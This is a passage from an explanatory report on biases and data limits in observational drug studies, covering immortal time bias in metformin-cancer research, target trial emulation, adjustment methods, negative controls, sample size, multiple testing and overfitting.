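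Researchers can introduce the same bias themselves. Hansford and colleagues describe a study that compared two knee replacement operations but included only patients who supplied data a year after surgery. The comparison was unfair if lasting pain made patients less likely to reply and response rates differed between the operations.

### Immortal time: metformin and cancer

Metformin, a long-established diabetes drug, seemed for several years to prevent cancer. Suissa recounts that a 2005 study of Scottish patients with diabetes linked it to 23% fewer cancers, and a later meta-analysis put the reduction in cancer cases or deaths at 31% (relative risk 0.69, 0.61 to 0.79). Metformin also inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory, which made the finding more believable.

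Many of the studies contained immortal time, a period in which a patient could not have had the outcome because of how the researchers defined the groups. For example, a study might follow people from their diabetes diagnosis and count anyone who takes metformin before getting cancer as a user from the first day. A woman who starts metformin after three years must have been alive and free of cancer for those years, yet the study counts all three as time on the drug. Anyone who gets cancer before their first prescription counts as a non-user.

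Suissa shows the size of the error with rounded figures from a study of inhaled steroids in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The study counted patients as users from the day they left hospital if they filled a prescription within 90 days. Suissa assumes that users waited 45 days on average, a total of 1,500 years for 12,000 people.

| How the analyst counts the waiting time | Users: deaths / person-years | Non-users: deaths / person-years | Rate ratio |
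|---|---|---|---|
| As treated | 1,000 / 9,000 | 1,400 / 9,000 | 0.71 |
| As untreated | 1,000 / 7,500 | 1,400 / 10,500 | 1.00 |

The patients and deaths are the same in both rows. When Suissa's team applied both methods to the records of 979 Canadian patients, the hazard ratio for death or readmission was 0.69 with the first and 1.00 with the second. A large randomised trial later found a hazard ratio for death of 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27) for inhaled steroids alone compared with placebo.

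Researchers can make this mistake even when they are trying to avoid it. The title of one COPD study described its designs as "free of immortal time bias". The study correctly defined users as the 1,091 patients who received a steroid prescription on the day they left hospital, but compared them only with the 538 who never received one all year, and dropped 2,769 who started later. Patients who died early had no chance to start later, so the comparison group included too many early deaths. The study reported a hazard ratio of 0.69. Suissa calculates that including the dropped patients would have given 1.48, perhaps because doctors prescribed steroids to sicker patients.

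The metformin studies had several errors of this kind, all of which made metformin look better. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* (Keys, Hallas and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 24 influential studies, 13 of which had immortal time bias. Nine had not dealt with time-window bias, which arises when researchers search a longer period for prescriptions in people without cancer than in people with it. Three compared metformin, usually the first drug for diabetes, with drugs that patients tend to start later in the disease.

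Randomised trials have since directly tested whether metformin prevents or treats cancer. The DPP Research Group followed people at high risk of diabetes for a median of 21 years (*Randomized Study of Metformin and Intensive Lifestyle Intervention on Cancer Incidence*, 2025). Goodwin, Chen and colleagues gave metformin or placebo to people with breast cancer (*Effect of metformin vs placebo on invasive disease-free survival*). Gillessen, Murphy and colleagues added metformin to standard treatment for metastatic prostate cancer (*Metformin for patients with metastatic prostate cancer starting androgen deprivation therapy*).

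| Trial | Patients in the main comparison | Outcome | Hazard ratio with metformin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPP Research Group | People at high risk of diabetes | New cancer | 0.90 (0.73–1.10) |
| Goodwin and colleagues | 2,533 with hormone-sensitive breast cancer | Invasive cancer or death | 1.01 (0.84–1.21) |
| Gillessen and colleagues | 1,874 with metastatic prostate cancer | Death | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |

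The diabetes prevention trial comes closest to testing the original claim because it counted new cancers. Its result is hard to reconcile with a 31% reduction but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Some people outside the metformin group began taking metformin as they developed diabetes, which would have hidden part of any benefit. *Metformin and cancer in type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review of the observational studies, likewise concludes that the large effects are unlikely to be causal but that some effect is possible.

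The mistake was expensive, even though nobody was using the records to get metformin approved for cancer. Keys and colleagues count over 300 registered trials of metformin in cancer treatment, and cite a meta-analysis of 22 such trials, with 5,943 participants, that found a hazard ratio of 0.98 for death. Laboratory results also encouraged these trials, but carefully checking the observational studies would have cost far less than running even one trial.

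Suissa advises reviewers to suspect immortal time bias whenever a cohort study reports a relative risk below 0.70. The 69% lower rate of Alzheimer's among sildenafil users, a relative risk of about 0.31, is below that threshold.

### Designing the analysis as a trial

Target trial emulation can prevent most of these timing errors if researchers write out every part of the imagined trial and match it to the records. For metformin and cancer, the protocol might look like this:

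| Element | Trial | Emulation in records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with type 2 diabetes, no cancer and no recent metformin | The same, using diagnosis codes and a year of earlier prescriptions |
| Treatment strategies | Start metformin now, or do not start | A first prescription this month, or none |
| Assignment | Chance decides | The doctor decides, and the analyst adjusts for the recorded reasons |
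| Follow-up | From assignment until cancer, death or five years | The same, or until the patient leaves the database |
| Outcome | First cancer | First cancer in the records or a cancer registry |
| Causal contrast | Effect of assignment, or of taking the drug throughout | Effect of starting, or of continuing |
| Assumptions | Chance makes the groups comparable | The records contain every important common cause of treatment and cancer |
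| Analysis | Compare the risks | Compare the risks after adjustment |

The most important rule is that a patient must meet the entry criteria, join a treatment group and begin follow-up at the same moment, as happens naturally in a trial. The analyst may not use anything that happens after this moment, called time zero, to decide which patients are eligible or which group they belong to.

Treatments are difficult to compare when they look identical at first. On the first day of chemotherapy for colon cancer, nobody can tell from the records which patients will have a short course and which a long one. When studies grouped patients by the length of the course they completed, everyone in the long group had necessarily survived it.

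One solution is to make two copies of each patient and put one in each treatment group. The analyst stops following a copy when the patient's treatment no longer fits its group, and gives the remaining copies extra weight to represent similar patients whose copies have dropped out. Hansford and colleagues describe a study that compared this method with grouping patients by the length of treatment they completed. Grouping by completed length gave a hazard ratio for death of 3.33 (1.04 to 10.65) with the shorter course. Copying gave 0.96 (0.43 to 2.14), the same estimate as a large trial (0.96, 0.85 to 1.08). The exact match is partly luck, because the interval from the copying method was so wide.

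Another solution is to emulate a new trial every month. Each month, the analyst compares people who start the drug with eligible people who do not, and then pools the months. An early study found an odds ratio for lung cancer of 0.23 among people who had taken statins for more than four years. A later team emulated a sequence of trials and found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05), in line with randomised trials.

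It can be unclear which patients a pooled estimate describes. In *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation*, Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues (2026) analysed treatment decisions in intensive care at two visits. The odds ratio was 1.68 at the first visit and 5.7 at the second, and the usual pooled figure was 2.53. Odds ratios can differ like this when the mix of patients changes, even if the treatment's effect on each kind of patient stays the same. Gervasoni and colleagues recommend deciding first whether to estimate the effect in the average trial, in the average eligible patient or in the patients present at the start, and only then choosing a statistical method.

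Design errors are common. According to Hansford and colleagues, over 75% of 200 observational drug studies had at least one avoidable bias from a misplaced time zero. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives the figure as 70%.

*Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* reviewed 200 target trial emulations and found that many did not report key parts of the trial they were imitating. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues therefore drew up the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. The checklist sets out each element of the ideal trial beside the matching step in the records. Cashin and colleagues also ask researchers to avoid the phrase "emulated trial" in the abstract, because readers might think the patients were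 randomised. A completed checklist makes errors easier to find, but it does not show that a study is sound.

Even in a perfect emulation of a randomized trial, doctors choose the treatment, so the analyst needs detailed data on why they chose it, as *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* explains.

### Comparing one drug with another

Comparing a drug with another drug for the same condition, called an active comparator, can reduce confounding even when nobody recorded severity. In the opening example, suppose doctors who have decided to treat a patient choose at random between two equally useless drugs. Each drug goes to 400 severe and 100 mild patients, and 26% of each group has a heart attack, so the ratio is correctly 1.

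Comparing two drugs fails if doctors save one of them for their sickest patients. A drug can also look good merely because the other one is worse. Keys and colleagues raise this problem for metformin, which most studies compared with sulfonylureas or insulin. Researchers have long suspected that both raise the risk of heart disease and death. A company choosing a new indication usually wants to know whether its drug is better than no treatment, and a comparison with another drug cannot show this unless the other drug's effect is known.

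### Adjusting for what the record contains

After choosing the groups, the analyst adjusts for the differences between them. With two levels of severity, the analyst can compare patients within each level, but when there are 200 recorded characteristics, hardly any two patients match on all of them.

A propensity score summarizes a patient's recorded characteristics as one number, the probability of receiving the drug. Among patients with the same true score, treated and untreated patients have the same mix of recorded characteristics, on average. Analysts can match treated and untreated patients with similar scores, or weight patients as in the drug screens described earlier. In the opening example, severe patients have a score of 0.8 and mild patients 0.2, and weighting gives the correct risk of 20% for both treated and untreated patients.

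An analyst can instead model the outcome, as in the S-learner described earlier, and average the predicted effects over all patients. This works if the outcome model is right, whereas weighting works if the propensity model is right.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two and needs only one of them to be right. A common version is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{m}_1(X_i) - \hat{m}_0(X_i) + \frac{A_i\,(Y_i - \hat{m}_1(X_i))}{\hat{e}(X_i)} - \frac{(1-A_i)(Y_i - \hat{m}_0(X_i))}{1-\hat{e}(X_i)}\right]$$

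Here $A_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ took the drug and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is the outcome, and $\hat{e}(X_i)$ is the propensity score. The predicted outcomes with and without the drug are $\hat{m}_1(X_i)$ and $\hat{m}_0(X_i)$. The first two terms give the outcome model's estimate of the drug's effect, and the fractions correct that estimate using the model's errors.

Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 26% risk for everyone with the drug and 14% for everyone without it, so it estimates that the drug raises risk by 12 percentage points. If the propensity scores are correct, correcting for the errors among treated patients lowers this estimate by six points, and correcting for the errors among untreated patients lowers it by another six, to the correct value of zero. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensity model wrongly gives everyone a score of 0.5, the errors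 average out to zero and the estimate is still correct. But if both models ignore severity, the estimate remains 12 points.

Double machine learning uses flexible methods, such as neural networks or collections of decision trees, for both models. The bias of the estimator above depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so it can be very small even when both models are slightly wrong.

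Flexible models can also memorise the patients they train on. If the outcome model memorised every $Y_i$, the errors in the formula would all be zero and could not correct the model's estimate. Cross-fitting prevents this by making each patient's predictions with models that were not trained on that patient. The analyst divides the patients into, say, five groups, trains both models on four of them, and makes predictions for the fifth. After repeating this for each group, the analyst puts all the predictions into the formula.

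Another version of double machine learning predicts the outcome from patient characteristics without using treatment, which gives $\hat{\ell}(X_i)$, and estimates

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i (A_i - \hat{e}(X_i))(Y_i - \hat{\ell}(X_i))}{\sum_i (A_i - \hat{e}(X_i))^2}$$

This estimator measures whether patients who got the drug more often than their records predicted also had more events than their records predicted. A patient with a predicted 50% chance of getting the drug counts about 25 times as much as one with a 1% chance. If the drug's effect varies between patients, the result therefore mostly describes those whose doctors were about as likely to prescribe it as not. Gervasoni and colleagues criticise a closely related estimator for emphasising these patients, who may not be the ones a developer cares about.

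Flexible machine learning can adjust for patterns that a simple regression misses. If the risk of a heart attack rises steeply after 70, but only in people with kidney disease, a regression that assumes risk rises in a straight line with age will adjust badly. A collection of decision trees can learn the pattern from the data. Flexible methods can also handle thousands of diagnosis codes, too many for a researcher to sort by hand. But they do not always adjust better. In the Alzheimer's screen by Zang and colleagues, plain logistic regression balanced the groups better than a neural network did.

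No model can adjust for a factor that influenced treatment but left no trace in the data. A model also can't correct a badly chosen time zero, the point at which follow-up starts. In Suissa's table, the ratio would still have been 0.71 even if the groups had been identical on the day they left hospital and the propensity scores had been perfect. All these methods also need overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment. This condition often fails in small groups.

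### When adjustment creates the bias

Adjusting for variables that the treatment itself affects can badly bias the estimate of the treatment's effect. It is tempting to include these variables in a model because they usually make its predictions much more accurate.

In a hypothetical randomised trial of a blood pressure drug, 20% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients have high blood pressure after six months. From then on, the risk of a stroke is 10% with high blood pressure and 2% without it, whether or not the patient takes the drug. The overall risk is therefore 3.6% with the drug and 6.8% without, so the drug prevents almost half of the strokes. If the analyst adjusts for blood pressure at six months, the estimated benefit disappears, because the drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure and the adjustment removes that effect.

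Adjustment can also make a drug appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose a drug has no influence on deaths but makes some people tired. A trial randomly gives it to half of 4,000 patients. In each group, 1,000 patients are frail, with a 20% risk of death, and 1,000 are robust, with a 5% risk. All the frail patients are tired with or without the drug, and the drug also tires 500 of the robust ones. Among tired patients, 20% of the untreated die, because all of them are frail, but only 15% of the treated die, because a third of them are robust. An analyst who adjusts for tiredness will conclude that the drug saves lives, even though the trial was randomised.

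This mistake is easy to make with text from clinical notes, so Fujita and Hattori would exclude from the main estimate any feature that might reflect the treatment or the outcome.

### Looking for bias that remains

Researchers can use negative controls to detect bias without knowing its cause. They run the same analysis on drug and outcome pairs that have no causal link, such as a blood pressure drug and ingrown toenails. The hazard ratios should cluster around 1. If most are below 1, the method probably makes drugs look better than they are.

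In the biobank screen by Levine and colleagues, the antibiotics that seemed to protect against dementia were close to being accidental negative controls.

With enough negative controls, researchers can correct a new result for the bias they find. This is empirical calibration. They work with the logarithms of the hazard ratios and estimate the average bias $\mu$ and how much the bias varies between pairs, $\sigma$. For a new estimate $\hat{\beta}$ with standard error $s$, they calculate

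$$z = \frac{\hat{\beta} - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

Suppose the negative controls centre on a hazard ratio of 0.90, with $\sigma = 0.15$, and a candidate drug has a ratio of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.06. Before calibration, $z$ is −4.8, which looks conclusive. After calibration, it is −1.1, and the hazard ratio becomes 0.83 with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.14. The drug might still work, but an analysis this biased often produces a ratio this low for drugs that do nothing. In a screen of hundreds of drugs, calibration would keep many drugs that only appear to work off the shortlist.

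The correction assumes that the candidate drug has the same kind of bias as the negative controls. This may be false. For example, doctors' reasons for prescribing a blood pressure drug may be strongly related to dementia but only weakly related to a control outcome such as toenail problems. The correction also assumes that the drug in each negative control has no effect on the outcome it is paired with.

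Sensitivity analysis takes a different approach and calculates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the result. If a hidden factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by $R$, and a share $p_1$ of treated patients and $p_0$ of untreated patients have it, a drug with no effect will show a risk ratio of

$$\frac{1 + p_1(R-1)}{1 + p_0(R-1)}$$

In the opening example, severe disease triples the risk, and 80% of treated patients have it, compared with 20% of the others. The formula gives 2.6/1.4, or 1.86, which is exactly the false effect.

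When researchers cannot guess these numbers, they can calculate an E-value. For a risk ratio above 1 it is $RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$, and for a ratio below 1 they first take the inverse. Treating the hazard ratio of 0.76 for gabapentin and Alzheimer's as a risk ratio gives an E-value of about 2. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it doubled the risk of Alzheimer's and was twice as common in the comparison group. A factor that raised the risk more would need a smaller imbalance. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, having early Alzheimer's could easily raise the risk sixfold, so this result is not very secure.

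An E-value covers only unrecorded confounding. A study with immortal time can have a large, reassuring E-value and still be completely wrong.

### Can notes stand in for unrecorded severity?

The reasons for treatment that are missing from a record's coded fields may often be in its written notes. A doctor may decide against a harsh treatment because a patient is frail but never enter a code for frailty. The notes may still describe how the patient walks, how much oxygen she needs and what she wants from her care. Fujita and Hattori argue that language models can recover this information, bringing a study of records closer to one that measured it in advance.

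Some results support this. In the coronary screen, adjusting for coded diagnoses and prescriptions removed about half of spironolactone's apparent harm, so notes that describe heart failure more directly might remove more. The statin and colon cancer emulations agreed with trials once researchers had fixed the timing, which suggests that the recorded data sometimes contain enough of the doctors' reasons. But Hansford and colleagues chose those examples to illustrate good design, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

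The evidence that such corrections are not enough is at least as strong. Borfitz reported that the method behind the coronary screen could correct for most biases in real-world data, yet the other half of spironolactone's apparent harm remained. Adding variables does not always bring the answer closer to the truth either. In the Alzheimer's screen, albuterol's apparent effect changed direction depending on which variables were used, and no trial shows which answer was right. Fujita and Hattori tested their proposal only on synthetic data. Doctors also act on impressions they never write down, so health records omit some of the reasons for their decisions.

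A hospital could test whether its notes capture severity well enough by having nurses score it before treatment in a random sample of patients. If adding their scores to the analysis changed the drug's estimated effect, the notes had left out something important.

The notes would have to record severity very accurately. Even if a language model classified 95% of the severe patients and 95% of the mild ones correctly in the opening example, adjusting for its labels would still leave a false risk ratio of about 1.18. A company looking for drugs that halve a risk could tolerate that error. But the same error would turn a true ratio of 0.83, the benefit that dapagliflozin showed in its heart failure trial, into about 0.98. An error of that size in the opposite direction could make a drug with no effect look about as good as dapagliflozin.

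## How much data is enough?

An unbiased study can still be useless if few of its patients had the outcome. Some databases cover more than 100 million people, but a study of one drug in one disease uses only a small fraction of them.

### From millions of patients to a few events

*Emulated Clinical Trials from Longitudinal Real-World Data* (Laifenfeld, Yanover and colleagues, 2021) searched two US databases for drugs that might delay dementia in people with Parkinson's disease. The databases covered more than 60 million and about 120 million people, but only 88,867 and 106,395, respectively, met the criteria, which included Parkinson's diagnoses on two separate dates and an age of at least 55.

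Applying a trial's entry criteria can remove many more patients. In *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records*, only 21% of 62,503 people starting one of two types of diabetes drug would have qualified for the trial the study imitated.

The analyst then keeps only new users, usually patients with at least a year of earlier records without the drug. There must also be enough similar patients who started a comparison drug. Laifenfeld and colleagues required 100 patients in each group in both databases, and only 218 drugs qualified. Follow-up is often shorter than planned. Laifenfeld's team planned to follow patients for two years but stopped when their treatment ended. In the claims database, users of the sleeping pill zolpidem were followed for 10.3 months on average.

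The last step is to count outcomes. In *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, Weaver, Voss and colleagues (2024) studied whether Remicade, an antibody for inflammatory diseases, causes non-infectious uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. They work for Johnson & Johnson, which makes the drug. They compared new users of Remicade with new users of similar drugs. They excluded Remicade patients who started before the comparison drugs were available, had a history of uveitis, had no follow-up, or had no close match in the other group.

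| Disease | Database | New Remicade users | Left after matching | Uveitis cases, Remicade | Uveitis cases, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory bowel disease | Pharmetrics (claims) | 22,451 | 10,169 | 12 | 42 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | MarketScan (claims) | 19,307 | about 4,400 | 10 | 18 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | Optum (EHRs) | 19,737 | 8,697 | 1–4 | 7 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Optum (EHRs) | 4,173 | 2,700 | 5 | 1–4 |

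For rheumatoid arthritis, the hazard ratio for uveitis with Remicade was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 10.47. The 2,700 users were too few to rule out either that Remicade prevents most cases of uveitis or that it increases them tenfold.

### Events matter more than patients

The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of events, $D$. If the two groups are the same size and the drug's effect is not extreme, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about

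$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}$$

To plan a study, researchers choose its power, the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need

$$D = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln \text{HR})^2}$$

A study needs about 630 events to have 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8. With 100 events, it has that power only if the ratio is about 0.57 or lower, and few drugs work that well.

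The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is. Observing 630 events takes 1,260 patients if half of them have the event, but 63,000 if only 1% do. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives a similar calculation for a heart failure trial. Detecting a hazard ratio of about 0.85 would take 1,156 events, and about 54% of the patients would die or go to hospital during the trial, so it would need roughly 2,140 patients.

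The 4 in the formula assumes groups of equal size, which health records rarely provide. If a share $p$ of patients takes the drug, the 4 becomes $1/(p(1-p))$. In *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival*, a plan for a study of British records, researchers calculated that they needed 1,344 events to detect a hazard ratio of 1.42, because only about one patient in 20 took the drugs. Equal groups would have needed about 255. Adding untreated patients soon stops helping, because the small number of events among users limits the precision. The researchers warn that the formula may be unreliable when the treated and untreated patients are very different.

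### Searching through hundreds of drugs

A search of many drugs, such as the Alzheimer's screen by Zang and colleagues, also produces false findings by chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 drugs, of which 10 help, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't help. The company should expect about 50 of the drugs that don't help to pass.

| Power | Helpful drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of the list that helps |
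|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 20% | 2 | about 50 | 4% |

In the earlier example, a $50 million trial was a reasonable bet if its chance of success exceeded 5%. By that standard, only the first list is worth testing, although both lists have about the same length and the same p-values.

Researchers can shorten the list by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the drugs they select. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, they rank the drugs from the smallest p-value to the largest. To keep the rate at or below 5% among 1,000 drugs, they compare the p-value in position $k$ with a limit of $0.05 \times k/1000$, which is 0.0005 for the tenth drug. They select the last drug whose p-value is at or below its limit, along with every drug ranked before it.

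At a threshold of 0.0005, however, a helpful drug that had an 80% chance of passing at the 5% threshold has only about a 20% chance. The company would find about two of the ten helpful drugs and an average of 0.5 false leads. A regulator would want a list this strict, but a company choosing what to examine next might accept many more false leads to find more of the helpful drugs.

Tuominen, Riise and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Medication Use and 8-Year Mortality Risk*, used Norway's national registries to test 219 drugs for an effect on deaths over eight years. They started with almost 4.5 million people, of whom 14,289 had Parkinson's disease. The comparison groups were well balanced for 193 drugs, and 23 of these were associated with fewer deaths at p < 0.05. At least 15 of the 23 were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

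### Why the winners look too good

The drugs that pass a test also tend to have exaggerated effect estimates, a bias called the winner's curse. In a small study, only a large estimate is statistically significant, so a drug with a modest benefit passes only when chance makes the benefit look bigger.

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, measured it using 23,747 results from randomised trials. They estimated that the median power was only 13%, and that a result just reaching significance overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation with 6% power, in which significant results were 9.7 times too large and 24% pointed in the wrong direction. A stricter threshold makes this worse because it lowers power, as *The Significance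 Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) explains.

In the Norwegian results, four of the drugs had fewer than 250 users each, and their apparent benefits ranged from 14.5 to 18.2 fewer deaths per 100 people. Five others had more than 1,500 users each, and their apparent benefits ranged from 4.3 to 8.7. The less common drugs might really be better, but the more likely explanation is that a small benefit could not have reached statistical significance in such small groups.

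A company that believes an exaggerated result will make its next trial too small. Suppose the hazard ratio estimated from the records is 0.65 and the true ratio is 0.92. The company will plan for about 170 events when it needs about 4,500. The trial will probably fail, and the company may wrongly conclude that the drug does nothing.

One remedy is to shrink each estimate towards no effect, with the most uncertain estimates shrinking most. If the true log hazard ratios of the drugs in a screen vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and one drug's estimate has standard error $s$, then

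$$\text{shrunken estimate} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times \text{original estimate}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a hazard ratio of 0.60 moves to 0.90 if its standard error is 0.2, but only to 0.66 if its standard error is 0.05. The analyst can estimate $\tau$ from the results of the whole screen. *Systematically exploring repurposing effects of antihypertensives* tested blood pressure drugs against 262 outcomes and analyzed the results with a hierarchical model, which applies this kind of shrinkage.

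### More data does not remove bias

Chance alone would have made only about five of the 193 Norwegian drugs look protective, so most of the 23 associations must have some other cause. Some may be real benefits, but the drugs that remained significant after correction included penicillin and a cough medicine containing ethylmorphine, an opioid. Ethylmorphine had an even stronger association with survival in the general population, more likely because doctors avoid giving an opioid to their frailest patients than because it helps people live longer. Tuominen and colleagues found similar results when they studied only younger or healthier patients, but the registries contained no direct measure of how advanced each person's Parkinson's was.

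A larger sample makes a biased result look more certain. Suppose a drug does nothing, but confounding produces a hazard ratio of 0.90. With 400 events, the 95% confidence interval is 0.74 to 1.09, which correctly includes 1. With 40,000 events, it is 0.88 to 0.92, which would be strong evidence of a benefit if there were no confounding.

Weaver and colleagues tried to detect this problem with 86 negative controls and rejected any analysis in which the controls showed too much bias. At the limit they allowed, bias alone could still give a drug with no effect a hazard ratio anywhere from 0.54 to 1.85, however many patients were in the study.

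### Overfitting and unstable predictions

Prediction models can also overfit when data are scarce, meaning that they learn chance patterns in their training data that will not recur in new patients. For example, if the only three patients with an unusual combination of diagnoses happened to die, a flexible model may learn that the combination is deadly.

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) show how much a model can depend on which patients it was trained on. They built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died. They built another using 500 of these patients, of whom 35 died. To test each model's stability, they drew 500 random samples from its training data, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and built a model from each sample.

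When the original large model estimated a patient's risk at 20%, the repeated models' estimates for that patient ranged from 15% to 25%. With the small dataset, the range was about 0% to 80%. This instability would not have been visible in the AUC, the usual accuracy score. The small model's AUC was 0.82, slightly better than the large model's 0.80, and it changed little from sample to sample. A company using the small model to pick high-risk patients for a trial could have picked quite different people if its data had come from another 500 patients.

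Riley and others have published formulas for the minimum size of a training dataset. As *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* explains, researchers calculate how many patients they need to meet each of three goals, then use the largest number:

- Limit how far overfitting exaggerates the effect of each predictor.
- Keep the model's fit to its training data close to its fit to new patients.
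- Estimate the overall risk of the outcome precisely.

These formulas are for regression. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simulation that works for any kind of model. The researcher starts with a plausible "true" model, uses it to generate many training datasets of a given size, builds a new model from each, and checks how closely the new models' predicted risks match the true ones.

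The researchers applied this to complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, using nine predictors. The older formulas gave a minimum sample size of 456 women. The true model had an AUC of 0.76. They also measured calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

| Method | Average AUC, 75 women | Average AUC, 456 women | Chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, 456 women |
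|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 36% |
| Lasso (regression that shrinks weak predictors) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53% |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0% |

Even at the recommended minimum, regression had only about an even chance of being well calibrated, and the two methods based on decision trees had no chance. The comparison favours regression because the true model was a regression. Flexible methods could do better where the real pattern is complicated, but they would still need enough data to learn it. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* notes that the datasets used for medical AI are often too small, and that researchers rarely justify their size.

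### Overlap and extreme weights

A large study can still lack the patients it needs. For example, if doctors never give a drug to people with kidney failure, the records contain no treated patients to compare with untreated ones (a lack of overlap), so they cannot show what the drug does in this group. A model will still produce an estimate, but it will be extrapolated from patients with healthier kidneys.

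When a drug is merely rare among some patients, the few who took it receive enormous weights. Suppose 99 treated patients each had an 80% chance of getting the drug, and one had a 1% chance. Weighting by the inverse of these chances counts each of the 99 as 1.25 patients and the last one as 100. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

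If one of 100 patients carries 45% of the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about five. The 100 patients then provide only as much information as five equally weighted ones. The estimated death rate is 45 percentage points higher if the heavily weighted patient dies than if that patient survives.

Analysts can cap the weights, which lets some bias back in, or leave out patients who were almost certain to get one of the treatments. Leaving patients out is often safer, but the result describes only those who remain. Weaver and colleagues required at least 35% of patients to have had a reasonable chance of either treatment, after allowing for the sizes of the groups. All five of their main analyses in psoriasis and psoriatic arthritis failed this test. Only four of their 20 main analyses across all diseases passed every check. The others failed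 most often because the groups remained unbalanced.

The choice of method matters more in small datasets. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026) reports simulations in which predicting each patient's outcome with and without treatment generally worked well, but did poorly when the sample was small and the outcome rare. A doubly robust method called TMLE was more stable in those cases.

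### Why subgroups need so much more data

Showing that a drug works better in one group than in another takes far more data than showing that it works on average. If a study has $D$ events and two equal subgroups, each subgroup has only $D/2$. The standard error of the difference between their log hazard ratios is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{D/2} + \frac{4}{D/2}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{D}}$$

When two subgroups have equal numbers of events, the estimated difference in effect between them has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many events. For example, 630 events are enough to detect an average hazard ratio of 0.8, but it takes about 2,520 to distinguish a drug with a ratio of 0.72 in one half and 0.89 in the other from one that works equally well in both. Detecting a difference half as large takes about 10,000 events,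 and detecting the original difference takes about 7,000 if one subgroup has only a tenth of the events.

A model that searches hundreds of possible subgroups can produce false findings, just as a screen of hundreds of drugs can. The dapagliflozin study by Li, Lee and colleagues searched for subgroups in data that included only 149 users of the drug, which helps to explain its extreme results.

### Getting more from few patients

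These problems are worst in rare diseases, which *Small Data Explainer* (2025) defines as those affecting fewer than one person in 2,000. A study may have a few dozen patients and thousands of measurements on each. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that even sound methods for finding causes can give unstable results and too many false discoveries with such data.

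**Pooling.** The most direct remedy is to find more patients at other hospitals. If hospital $k$ estimates a log hazard ratio $\hat{\beta}_k$ with standard error $s_k$, the simplest combined estimate gives more weight to the more precise results:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum_k \hat{\beta}_k / s_k^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}$$

Weaver and colleagues combined their three bowel disease analyses, which had about 90 cases of uveitis in total, and found a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.38 to 1.40). None of the three databases had enough cases to be useful alone, but the combined result makes a large increase in risk unlikely.

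Hospitals can often analyze their data together without sharing patients' records. In a federated analysis, each hospital runs the same program on its own data and sends back only summary results. To train a shared model, each hospital calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its patients better, and a central computer averages the changes. The hospitals then repeat the process with the updated model. Very small hospitals are still hard to include. In four of Weaver's 20 main analyses, at least one group had no cases, so it was impossible to calculate a useful hazard ratio.

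Bayesian methods let researchers combine a small study with earlier external data. Suppose 4 of 10 untreated patients in a trial get worse (40%), compared with 120 of 200 similar patients in a registry (60%). If the researchers choose to count each registry patient as a tenth of a trial patient, the registry adds the equivalent of 20 patients, 12 of whom got worse. The combined estimate is then 16 out of 30, or 53%.

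The difficult part is choosing how much weight to give the registry data. If the registry's patients were sicker than those in the trial, borrowing from it makes the untreated group look worse and the drug look better. An external control arm with no trial patients in it depends entirely on the outside data.

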